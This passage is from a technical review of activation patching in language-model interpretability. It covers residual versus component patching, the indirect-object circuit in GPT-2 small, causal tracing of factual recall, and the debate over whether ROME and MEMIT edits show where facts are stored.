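This sharp drop suggests that layer 18 reads most of the length information. If many earlier layers had already passed it on, the effect would have faded gradually across them. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore searched only layer 18 and found three heads that read from "-word". Their combined output grows as the sentence approaches its target length.

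A handover occurs in the layers where one column goes dark and another becomes bright, and these are the layers to search for the attention heads responsible. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes the unavoidable handover from the changed word to the last token in OLMo-2-13B, for prompts where the answer repeats the subject of an earlier sentence.

Different pieces of information in one prompt can move between tokens at different layers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that when a Llama model adds a number to a weekday, the number reaches the last token at layer 15. Patches at the weekday token work until about layer 17, which suggests that a head in layer 18 copies the weekday to the last token. At layer 15, a patch at the last token can therefore transfer the number without the weekday, but no later patch there can transfer the weekday alone, because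 the number is already present when the weekday arrives.

In a gradual handover, both columns are partly bright for several layers. This happens if one head in layer 9 and another in layer 11 each copy half of the signal to the last token, and their effects add. Between those layers, half the signal has been copied and the other half has not, so denoising either position gives a recovery of 0.5. Averaging over prompts can produce the same pattern. If half of the prompts have a sharp handover at layer 9 and the rest have one at layer 11, the average between those layers is also 0.5 in both columns, though no single prompt has that pattern. Heatmaps for individual prompts distinguish the two cases. The surname example used a single prompt, so averaging cannot explain its gradual handover at around layer 10.

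A bright cell at an unexpected token, such as "Hart" or the comma, might reflect a copy of the changed word, a mark that helps a later head find something, or the result of combining several words. Distinguishing these possibilities requires experiments beyond the heatmap.

### Information gathered at the end of a phrase

In larger models, the intermediate positions that carry information are often punctuation marks or the last word of a phrase. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found one such position when they asked LLaMA-2-13B to judge whether statements were true. Their prompt gave two labelled examples and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They patched in states from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and measured how far the model shifted from "FALSE" to "TRUE".

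The bright cells formed three groups: at the city, at "Canada" and the full stop after it, and at the end of the prompt. The model cannot combine the city with the country before "Canada", so that is the first position where it could work out whether the statement is true. Marks and Tegmark proposed that the middle group stores the result. The sweep alone does not establish this, because the same cells would be bright if the model had only copied the city's name there.

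A second experiment gives better evidence. They took the average difference between the activations for true and false statements about cities, including negated ones, and added it to the middle group while the model read false statements about Spanish words. This moved the model's verdict 85% of the way to its verdict on true statements. Subtracting the difference while the model read true statements moved the verdict 97% of the way to its verdict on false ones. City names could not explain these effects, because the test statements were about Spanish words.

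It is less certain whether the difference represents truth itself. Marks and Tegmark repeated the procedure with the difference between likely and unlikely text unrelated to facts. This still moved the verdicts by 70% and 54%, and they could not explain why.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, called this gathering of information the "summarization motif". They first saw it in GPT-2 small, on prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Most of the bright cells were at the adjective and the verb, but the second "movie" was also bright at layers 8 and 9. This fits the behavior of individual heads, since heads 7.1 and 7.5 write sentiment to that word and heads 8.5 and 9.2 read it from there.

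Tigges and colleagues next tested how much a larger model, Pythia-2.8b, relies on such a summary when the original words are still available. They used short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and the model had to predict whether one of the two would feel excited or nervous about a gala. They patched the vectors that attention heads read from each position, rather than the whole stream, and held the attention patterns fixed so that the model could not attend elsewhere.

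| Patched positions | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Phrases such as "John hates parties", without the comma | −38% |
| Only the commas after those phrases | −37% |
| Phrases and commas together | −75% |

The commas had as much effect as all the words before them, and the two effects were almost exactly additive, so the model was using both sources and neither was just a backup for the other. In a version with full stops after the phrases, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases when the question followed directly, but 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens came in between.

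These stories are artificial, so Tigges and colleagues also used real film reviews that the model had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas caused nearly half of that drop, lowering accuracy to 82%, even though the reviews were not written to place commas after emotional phrases.

Punctuation can gather other kinds of information too. Dunefsky and colleagues gave their Llama model two random strings of equal length, each between backticks, and had it predict where a third would end. When they replaced the activations at the closing backticks with those from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted a shorter third string. They replaced the activations at every layer at once, so the result identifies the position but not the layer.

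Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* that the residual stream at a comma encodes a position in an image. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B as it listed the letters that appear inside a given shape in a row of panels. They copied the stream at the comma after the first letter into another run that had not yet written any letters. At layer 20, this made the second run skip a panel in 91% of cases, as if it had already reported it. At layer 21 the figure was 70%, and from layer 22 the patch had a different effect. A sweep that sampled only every fifth layer could easily have missed an effect that spans so few layers.

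### Differences between models

Punctuation seems to be a good place to look for information about earlier text in general. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) tested how well the preceding text could be reconstructed from the activations at a single token in OPT, Phi and Llama models. Punctuation and determiners such as "the" gave the best reconstructions, and nouns were among the worst. This shows that the information is present at those tokens, but not that the models use it from there.

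Patching results vary much more from model to model. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, then swapped either the first sentence or only its full stop between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the effect of swapping the full stop peaked at layer 4, just as the effect of swapping the sentence finished falling, so the full stop appears to take over from the sentence there. In a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, the share of answers that followed the swapped full stop jumped from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4 and then dropped back. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, swapping the full stop had almost no effect at any layer. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the length of text each model can handle, or the way Gemma was trained, might explain this,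 but they did not test either idea.

Model size also matters, but not always in the same direction. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models that Marks and Tegmark tested gathered information at the full stop for both cities and Spanish translations, while the 70-billion-parameter model did so only for cities. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports the opposite trend for rhymes. The experiment patched states from a line of verse ending in "fear" into one ending in "fright", and did the same with similar pairs, to see whether the next line's rhyme would change to match. Patching the line break had no effect in the smaller Gemma-3 models, but in the 27-billion-parameter model it switched the rhyme in up to 63% of cases, at layer 33. Patching the comma just before the line break had almost no effect. In Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters, patching the line break never had much effect,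 though patching the rhyming word itself worked well.

Because of this variation, an experimenter cannot assume that the final full stop holds the model's information about a sentence. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises methods that train probes only on the last token because they make this assumption, and argues that the right position is not known in advance. An experimenter can look for it by sweeping over all positions, but must repeat the sweep for each new model and type of prompt.

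## Residual patching compared with patching component outputs

Experimenters patch component outputs to find which attention head or MLP supplied the information at a layer and position where residual patching has a large effect. The procedure is the same, except that the clean vector replaces only what one component adds to the stream. Everything else that sums to form the residual stream keeps its corrupted value at that point.

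### Three heatmaps of one task

Nanda makes this comparison on GPT-2 small in TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook. The task, indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

The notebook uses eight prompts in four pairs. The prompts in a pair differ only in which name the second clause repeats, so each can serve as the corrupted version of the other. The logit difference averages 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones. The averages are opposite because both runs use the same eight prompts with the answers swapped. Pairing the prompts also cancels any general preference for one name. For example, a constant in GPT-2's final normalisation step always gives "John" 1 logit more than "Mary".

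Nanda ran three denoising sweeps over the 12 layers and 15 tokens. Nearly all the strong cells were in two columns.

| Patched state | At the repeated name | At the final token |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before each layer | Recovery near 1 until layer 7 | Recovery near 1 from about layer 9 |
| Attention output | Some early layers matter | Layers 7, 8 and 9 help, layers 10 and 11 do not |
| MLP output | Only layer 0 matters much | Little effect |

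In the residual heatmap, information about the repeated name seems to stay at that name for seven layers and then move to the end of the prompt. The attention heatmap shows that some early layers add something useful at the repeated name long before the information moves. It also shows that layer 9 adds something useful at the final token, even though a residual patch there already recovers nearly the whole answer before layer 9 runs.

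Nanda thinks the bright cell for MLP 0 is misleading as evidence about the task. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP seems to extend the initial token lookup, so later layers get information about which word is at a position mostly from this MLP's output. The repeated name is the only word that differs between the prompts, so patching MLP 0 at that position is much like replacing the name itself, and the same cell would probably be bright for any task in which one word changes. Nanda has only suggestive evidence for this account, and guesses that MLP 0 behaves this way because GPT-2 uses a single matrix for both the lookup and the final readout.

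The dark cells for the other MLPs are also easy to overinterpret. They show only that no single one of these MLPs contributes much to the difference between the two prompts. The model may still need the later MLPs as a group. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied the same task in much more detail and found that knocking out any single MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them together left the model unable to do the task. The effect of patching MLP outputs also depends on the task, and is strong in causal tracing of factual recall.

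### A running total and a single addition

The heatmaps differ because a residual state is a running total, while a component output is one addition to it. Suppose a head writes something important in layer 2 and the model doesn't use it until layer 10. The residual heatmap stays bright at that token position through the layers in between, but the component heatmap is bright only at layer 2.

A residual column can also stay equally bright across a layer that does important work. Let $d^{(l)}$ be the clean state minus the corrupted state at one position after layer $l$. A denoising patch adds exactly this difference to the corrupted stream. If the rest of the model were linear, the recovery would be $R^{(l)} = g^{(l)} \cdot d^{(l)}$, where the vector $g^{(l)}$ gives the sensitivity of the score to each number in the state. The layer's own additions at that position differ between the two runs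 by $\Delta^{(l)}$, so $d^{(l)} = d^{(l-1)} + \Delta^{(l)}$. Subtracting one row of the heatmap from the next gives

$$R^{(l)} - R^{(l-1)} = \underbrace{g^{(l)} \cdot \Delta^{(l)}}_{\text{written}} - \underbrace{\big(g^{(l-1)} - g^{(l)}\big) \cdot d^{(l-1)}}_{\text{read}}$$

The written term is the recovery from patching only what layer $l$ adds at this position. The read term is the part of the earlier state's effect that passes through layer $l$'s components, at this position or later ones, instead of staying in the stream. The change from one row to the next is the written term minus the read term, so it can be zero even when both are large.

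This happened in the two-position model described earlier, where an MLP doubled the number at A. The MLP read 0.5 of the recovery and wrote 0.5, so A's column didn't change. When attention then copied the number to B, the read term at A and the written term at B were both 1, so the recovery visibly moved from A's column to B's.

Layer 9 in GPT-2 small behaves like the doubling MLP. Heads in this layer copy the right name to the final token, using information that layers 7 and 8 have already written to that token's stream. Patching the stream before layer 9 gives the corrupted run's own heads the information they need to copy the right name, while patching after layer 9 supplies the name directly. Recovery is close to 1 in both cases, so the residual heatmap doesn't show layer 9's contribution.

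The notebook confirms the layer's role by applying the model's final readout to the stream at intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens. By this measure, the model can't do the task at all until layer 7, and almost all of its performance comes from attention in layer 9.

Layers 10 and 11 contain heads that lower the logit of the right answer, which is "Mary" in the clean run and "John" in the corrupted run. Patching in these heads' clean output therefore moves the score away from the clean answer. A residual patch includes these negative contributions along with everything else, so its recovery stays near 1.

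A jump between rows is most informative at a position whose state was the same in both runs before the layer. There $d^{(l-1)}$ is zero, so the layer has no difference to read at that position, and the whole jump comes from what the layer wrote. The final token before layer 7 is close to this case. Even there, the jump is a poor measure of any one component, because it combines the effects of all 12 heads in the layer and its MLP, and because real models are not linear.

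### A decisive layer in multiple-choice questions

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch in Olmo 7B Instruct, a 32-layer model. They gave it questions with four lettered options and patched only at the last token. The source prompt asked the same question with the options reordered, so a different letter was correct. In their simplest task, the prompt stated the answer ("Corn is yellow. What color is corn?"), and the model only had to find the matching letter.

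Patching the stream after layer 24 or later layers switched the letter the model predicted, while patching it just before layer 24 did not. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that the layers after 24 mainly carry the information forward. Yet when they applied the final readout to each layer's stream, the chosen letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29. The later layers evidently do change how the answer is represented, but residual patches don't show this because the answer has already been settled.

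In earlier experiments with an older Olmo model and two options per question, layer 21 was decisive. Wiegreffe and colleagues then patched the attention and MLP outputs separately and traced the switch to attention. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the effect built up gradually between layers 15 and 21, again through attention. The researchers caution that patching states one at a time treats them as independent, and that testing every combination would take too much computation.

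### From attention layers to heads

To find the heads behind the GPT-2 results, Nanda patched the output of each of the 144 heads separately, at all positions at once, and ten heads stood out.

A head's output depends on where it attends and on what it reads there (the values). Nanda also patched each separately, and the two effects added up to roughly the effect of patching the head's whole output.

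| Heads | Where they write | Where they attend | What matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | The repeated name | Its first occurrence, or the word after that | Where they attend |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The final token | The repeated name | What they read |
| 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | The final token | The name that appears once | Where they attend |

The middle group attends to the same position in both prompts, but the information there differs. The early and late groups attend to different positions depending on which name is repeated. Together, the results suggest that early heads first detect the repetition, middle heads then carry that information to the final token, and late heads use it to attend to the other name instead of the repeated one. Of the late heads, 9.9 then copies that name to the output, while 10.7 and 11.10 make it less likely to be the output.

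All ten heads belong to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had already found. Their test set was far larger, with over 100,000 sentences, but the average logit difference was almost the same at 3.56. They used path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the logits or the route into one later head. This separates a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. They started with the heads that directly affect the logits and worked backwards, looking at each step for earlier heads that influenced the ones they had found.

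The ten heads include all four in the middle group, which Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads because they stop later heads from attending to the subject's name. But the list includes only one of the three main "name movers", 9.9, and none of the heads that help detect repetition by recording at each word which word came before it.

The same is true of the backup name movers, which are an example of the serial redundancy described earlier. They copy the right name only after the regular name movers are knocked out, so patching in their ordinary clean outputs restores little. A knockout experiment can reveal them, but the experimenter is then studying a model that has already changed its behaviour in response to the damage. Even the 26-head circuit failed the hardest tests that Wang and colleagues set for it, so it isn't a complete list that can be used to score the quicker method.

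### When a head needs the rest of the stream

A head can also look unimportant because its output has an effect only in combination with something else. This happened with the layer-14 heads in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, which asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, for the larger of two numbers. A clean prompt might contain 99 and 61, and the corrupted prompt 12 and 61. A successful patch makes the model answer "12". The patch transfers the position of the larger number, and the model takes the number at that position from the corrupted prompt.

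Patching a single head had almost no effect, so the experiment restored clean information from layer 13 alongside each head patch. It restored the whole layer-13 stream with three numbers, but only the direction that encodes the second number with two. This restoration can have an effect of its own, so the search also measured it without any head patch. Only the improvement over this baseline can count as the head's contribution.

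The search identified head 14, which attends from the second number to the first. The experiment then tested single directions on 400 pairs of prompts. The table shows how often each patch at the second number's position made the model begin its answer with the expected digit.

| Patched at the second number | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stream after layer 13 | 0% | 98% |
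| First number's direction, in head 14's output | 46% | 0% |
| Second number's direction, in the layer-13 stream | 0% | 79% |
| Both directions | 67.5% | 88.5% |
| Whole stream after layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |

When the first number changes, the residual patch's effect jumps from 0% to 82.5% across layer 14, which correctly points to that layer. Head 14's direction alone achieves 46%. Restoring only the second number's direction has no effect, but restoring it along with the head's direction raises the result to 67.5%. The effect of the same head output therefore depends on the residual stream it is added to. This is probably because MLP neurons in layers 14 and 15 compare the two numbers, and many of these neurons respond only to particular ranges or combinations of them.

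The 46% is well above "almost no effect". An optimisation procedure chose the direction for its influence on the answer, which may explain why patching it has a larger effect than an ordinary head patch.

Restoring a whole stream also brings along information unrelated to the comparison. When the second number changes, patching the whole layer-13 stream gives the expected first digit in 98% of cases but the expected whole number in only 11.5%. In one case, the clean prompt had 55 and 70, the corrupted prompt had 55 and 33, and the patched model answered "30", with the 3 from the corrupted prompt and the 0 from the clean one. Patching only the second number's direction avoids most of this, giving the expected first digit in 79% of cases and the expected whole number in 78.5%.

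The experiment also combined the two kinds of patch in the opposite way, patching both numbers' directions into the stream while holding selected MLP neurons at their corrupted values. Any drop in the patch's success shows how much of its effect passes through those neurons, which corresponds to the read term in the formula above. Holding just 12 neurons fixed, six in each of layers 14 and 15, reduced the success rate significantly. These tests mostly show what is enough to change the answer rather than what is necessary for it.

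### An effect spread over many heads

Sometimes many heads each contribute a small part of the effect. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave Gemma-2 9B examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=", for which the examples call for the answer 7. They then patched in activations from a prompt with ordinary sums and measured how far the model returned to answering 6.

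The residual heatmap showed information moving from the answers in the examples to the last equals sign. In the attention heatmap, layers 35 and 38 stood out at the example answers, and layers 32, 36 and 39 stood out at the last equals sign. Unlike in the name task, several MLP layers also mattered. Ye and colleagues suggest that attention heads supply an instruction to add 1 and that later layers, including MLPs, help carry it out, but they didn't test the MLPs' role further.

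Ye and colleagues then used path patching to identify six individual heads that carry the extra step from the examples to the final sum. One of them, head 39.7, accounted for 27% of the gap between the two prompts. When they replaced the outputs of all six heads with those from the ordinary prompt, accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads changed little.

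Adding 1 to an input $x$ takes several heads, whose effects combine in the residual stream to favour $x+1$. Head 39.7 raises the logit of $x+1$, head 32.1 raises the logits of all digits above $x$, head 28.6 lowers the logit of $x-1$, and head 24.9 lowers the logit of $x$. Heads 28.6 and 24.9 weren't among the original six because Ye and colleagues had listed only heads that moved the score by more than 2%.

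This cutoff excluded heads that contribute to the task. The full circuit has 18 heads, and keeping only those heads recovered 78.4% of the gap between ordinary and altered addition. With the circuit alone, the ordinary answer's logit was still 0.56 higher on average than the altered answer's, whereas in the whole model the altered answer's was 1.26 higher. Adding six more heads, each below the 2% cutoff, raised the recovered share to 89%. The search also used prompts with only four examples, on which the model was right just 33% of the time, so it may have missed heads that matter when the model performs the task reliably.

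### Patching weights to find the source

Patching a component's output can still make that component seem responsible for earlier computation, as it did for attention in the two-position model. Similarly, head 9.9 in GPT-2 small writes the right name only because earlier heads direct its attention to that name.

Sun and colleagues' weight patching method tries to avoid this by copying weights from an instruction-tuned model into its base version. The transplanted component then gets its input from the base model's earlier layers. If it merely passes on a signal that those layers don't produce, its score should be low.

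To score the result, they first compute a task vector, the average difference that an instruction makes to the tuned model's residual stream at a chosen layer and position. $F$ measures how closely a model's stream at that point matches the task vector. The score for component $c$ has the same form as recovery:

$$E(c) = \text{average over inputs of } \frac{F(\text{base with } c\text{'s tuned weights}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

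One comparison used the same measure to score weight patching and activation patching, which copies a component's activation from the tuned model into the base model. On an instruction to write in capital letters, the two methods' lists of top components had little in common. The early-layer sources on the weight-patching list were mostly individual MLP neurons.

Further experiments support the idea that these components have different functions. Removing a few of the top heads from the activation list badly damaged performance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of it, as one would expect if they relay information. Removing the early neurons from the weight list did even more damage, and restoring them recovered much more of the performance.

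Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons feed the top 20 heads on the activation list. Averaged over six tasks and all 20 heads, about 35% of the traced neurons were also on the weight-patching list, compared with about 55% for the best-matching head. But the tracing and the weight patching both use the weight changes from training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods.

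The preference for early layers may partly come from the method. An early component receives nearly the same input in the base model as in the tuned one, so its new weights can work normally. A later component might perform an essential new computation but need inputs that only the tuned model's early layers produce. If patched alone, it would score as poorly as a component that only relays information. The method also copies only each attention head's query and output weights, because several heads can share the same key and value weights. It could therefore miss a head whose important changes are in its key or value weights.

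Only six of the instruction types in the benchmark gave a task vector strong enough to use. Patching every neuron exactly took about 25 hours for a model with 3 billion parameters and about 20 days for one with 13 billion. A gradient-based approximation takes under half a minute, but its top 1,000 neurons included only 49% of those on the exact list for the larger model and 80% for the smaller one.

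Weight patching is used to find the components in which training stored a new ability, and it requires two versions of a model that differ in that ability. In the name task, the clean and corrupted runs use the same weights, so copying weights from one to the other would change nothing.

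## Factual recall and the question of where facts are stored

To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model has to get "Seattle" from its weights, because the word isn't in the prompt. In the name and docstring tasks, the answer was in the prompt and the heatmaps showed how it moved. Patching activations shows which states carry a fact during a run, but researchers have argued since 2022 over whether it also shows which weights store the fact.

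### Causal tracing on 1,000 facts

Meng and colleagues traced facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. They took the facts from CounterFact, their own dataset of short statements about people, places and products. They sampled 1,000 of the prompts for which GPT-2 XL generated the right answer before any other capitalised word.

Adding noise to the subject's embeddings, with ten noise samples per prompt, lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Clean states were then restored one at a time.

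They scored the results with two quantities from mediation analysis. If $P[o]$ is the probability of the right answer $o$ in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run, then

$$\text{total effect} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h_i^{(l)} = P_{*,\ \text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect is how much restoring one state raises it again. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives a recovery score based on probability instead of logit difference.

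The total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. The largest average effects at the subject's last token were as follows.

| Restored at the last subject token | Average indirect effect (points) | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| The residual stream at layer 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs from ten adjacent layers | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs from ten adjacent layers | 1.6 | 9% |

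The three rows are not directly comparable, because the first comes from restoring a single vector, while the others come from restoring ten at once, from four layers before the plotted layer to five after it. Meng and colleagues used these windows because restoring one MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect, which they took as a sign that the information builds up over several layers. The 6.6 points are therefore the combined effect of a group of MLPs, and no single one accounts for much of it. The figure for the single state is also uncertain, because an appendix to the paper describes the same peak as a rise to 15.0%, which would be only about 6.5 points.

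The model's structure guarantees a strong effect in the last layers at the end of the prompt. Attention outputs had a larger effect there than at the subject. The new finding was a group of strong effects in the middle layers at the last token of the subject.

The subject's last token is the first position from which the model can attend to the whole name, so we would expect some of the effect to be concentrated there. It might also have stood out just because it was the last corrupted token. Meng and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the next token as well, and the subject's last token still had a strong, though somewhat smaller, effect.

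Individual facts do not all follow the average. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the important token was "Mitsubishi", and for the maker of Windows Media Player it was "Windows". The best layer also varied, and choosing it separately for each fact raised the average probability to 19.5%, more than any fixed layer did.

### Freezing the later MLPs

A restored state at layer 5 might matter because later tokens read it directly, or because MLPs in the following layers turn it into something that later tokens can use. An ordinary heatmap cannot distinguish these. Meng and colleagues therefore changed the target run:

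1. Run the corrupted prompt and save every MLP output at the subject's last token.
2. Run it again and restore the clean state at that token after one layer.
3. At that token, overwrite the MLP outputs in the later layers with the saved ones, so that they cannot respond to the restored state.

The restored state can now influence the answer only by routes that avoid those MLPs, mainly through attention heads at later tokens that read it. Restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring one in higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Freezing the attention outputs in the same way produced no such change.

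This is better evidence about components than the heatmap alone. MLPs must further process an early state at the subject before it can produce the right answer, and that processing is largely finished by the upper-middle layers.

The MLPs' contribution is harder to establish. They might supply "Seattle", or they might only identify "Space" and "Needle" together as the name of a landmark, a step other components depend on to retrieve its location. Noise on the name disrupts both steps, so restoring the name repairs both. The frozen outputs also come from a run with a garbled subject, so they add wrong information as well as removing the right information.

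### From an important state to a stored fact

Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add memorised properties of it. In their account, these additions build up in the residual stream at the subject's last token, and attention in later layers copies the relevant ones to the end of the prompt.

Tracing shows that MLP outputs at certain layers affect the answer, but those outputs depend on the MLPs' inputs as well as their weights, so tracing alone does not show that the weights store facts. The proposal that they do also drew on earlier work that treated MLPs as memories, in which an input pattern (the key) retrieves an output vector (the value). If MLPs work this way, changing the value that one key retrieves should change one fact.

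ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method they built to test this, edits the second weight matrix $W$ of one MLP. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it first records the activations inside the MLP at "Needle", averaged over 50 random pieces of preceding text. This average is the key $k_*$. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it at that token. Finally, it changes the matrix to

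$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the subject now retrieves the new value. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the change to other memories small.

Meng and colleagues tested the edit on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. It made the new answer more likely than the true one almost every time for the original prompt and in 96.4% of cases for rewordings. For related subjects that should not have changed, the true answer was more likely in 75.4% of cases after editing, down from 78.1% before. They also tried edits at every combination of layer and token. Edits at the subject's last token worked best, and they generalised best at layer 18, close to the layers identified by tracing.

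In a follow-up paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) repeated the tracing on 501 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, and found the same two groups of strong cells. Freezing the MLPs made a large difference up to layer 8 and less after that, so they spread their edits over layers 3 to 8. With this method, MEMIT, they inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J. The new answer was more probable than the true one for 98.9% of the original prompts and 88.6% of the rewordings, while the score on related subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, which puts each edit in a single layer, began to degrade at 32 facts.

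These results are strong evidence that facts are stored in the middle MLPs. Restoring states, freezing MLPs and editing weights all identify the same token and roughly the same layers. The edits also hold when the prompt is reworded, and thousands of them fit into these layers, which would be surprising if the layers had nothing to do with facts.

However, the edits are narrower than a change of belief. Meng and colleagues note that ROME treats "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" as separate associations, and changing both takes two edits. In GPT-2, editing where "cheese" comes from did not affect "fromage", though it did affect some named cheeses. ROME seems to rewrite a link from a particular name to an answer.

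### Other models and memorised phrases

The tracing pattern has held up well. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports it in four models, including some that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. In each, MLPs dominated an early site at the subject's last token, and attention dominated a late site where the answer appears.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found an exception to the role of the MLPs. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token generally had the largest effect. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs had a large effect too. But when they restored clean states in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters while holding the most important attention layers at their corrupted values,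 the effect fell by only 8%, compared with 84% when they held the most important MLP layers at theirs.

Choe and colleagues suggest that information can bypass a blocked attention layer. They then set the attention outputs at the subject's last token to zero in five layers at a time. Doing this in the early layers of the Qwen models sharply reduced the number of words related to the subject among the model's top predictions, and they concluded that these models store many facts in early attention.

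Their results also fit a less surprising explanation, in which early attention has to bring the parts of a name together at its last token before any MLP there can respond to the whole name. Restoring that step would help recall, and removing it would hurt, even if the attention weights stored no facts.

The layer at which information moves from the subject to the final token depends on what the model has to recall. In GPT-2 XL, a comparison of about 40 prompts with noise on a single token gave these approximate layer ranges for the move.

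| Type of prompt | Example | Layers of the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised string | ".co.uk" | 7–13 |
| Memorised English phrase | "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia" | 15–22 |
| Fact | "The capital city of Wales is called Cardiff" | 25–35 |

One explanation is that GPT-2 XL builds up a richer representation of the subject over many layers, and that facts need more of this buildup than set phrases do. But the model is also more confident about the phrases, which could affect the result. In a factual prompt, the representation at the final token also has to encode what is being asked before the model can retrieve the answer, so the delay may not come from the subject at all.

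### Does tracing predict where edits work?

If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, an edit to that fact should work best at that layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction separately for each fact, whereas the earlier comparisons had averaged over many facts.

In "Does Localization Inform Editing?", Hase et al. (2023) used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they restored MLP outputs in a five-layer window and took the strongest effect at any token as the layer's tracing score. They then used ROME to replace the correct answer with a false one, editing each fact separately at nine layers between 1 and 28. Their main success measure, the rewrite score, is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

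At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing score and rewrite score was −0.13. Facts that traced strongly to that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Share of variance explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Tracing score | 0.016 |
| Edited layer | 0.947 |
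| Both | 0.948 |

Once the edited layer is known, the tracing score adds almost nothing to predictions of whether an edit will succeed. For many facts, the tracing score peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet the edits still succeeded.

Inserting a false fact may be the wrong test, since an edit could override an old fact without changing it. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks, including erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give the right answer when the subject is noisy, which closely matches the set-up of causal tracing. They used ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. Across all combinations, the tracing score explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variance. It explained the most in the noisy-subject task, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the traces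 to choose a layer.

### What defenders of the storage hypothesis can still say

A defender of tracing can object that the rewrite scores varied too little to leave much to explain. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the 0.947 may only reflect ROME's failure at layer 28. This objection is weaker for the other tasks and editing methods, where the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average and left much more for the tracing score to explain. The result also held for rewordings and related subjects, for another dataset and for GPT-2 XL.

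A better defence is that the hypothesis never tied each fact to one layer. Meng and colleagues conjectured from the start that any middle MLP could store any fact, citing evidence that transformers tolerate changes in layer order. On that view, the average trace identifies a suitable range of layers, and the exact peak for one fact has no special meaning. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, but they find this puzzling given other evidence that swapping layers badly damages a model.

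The peak for a single fact may also be too unstable to predict anything. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for tracing and editing facts, placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". This instability helps explain the missing correlation. It also counts against treating the peak as the place where the fact is stored, since rewording the prompt doesn't change the weights.

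The finding about tokens is better supported than the finding about layers. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token, and that ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. In their view, tracing shows where states carry factual information, while editing shows where an intervention can change the output. If so, a successful edit at a layer is not evidence that the fact was stored there. ROME and MEMIT then provide much less support for the storage hypothesis, and the freezing experiment becomes the more important evidence.

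### Minimal computation paths

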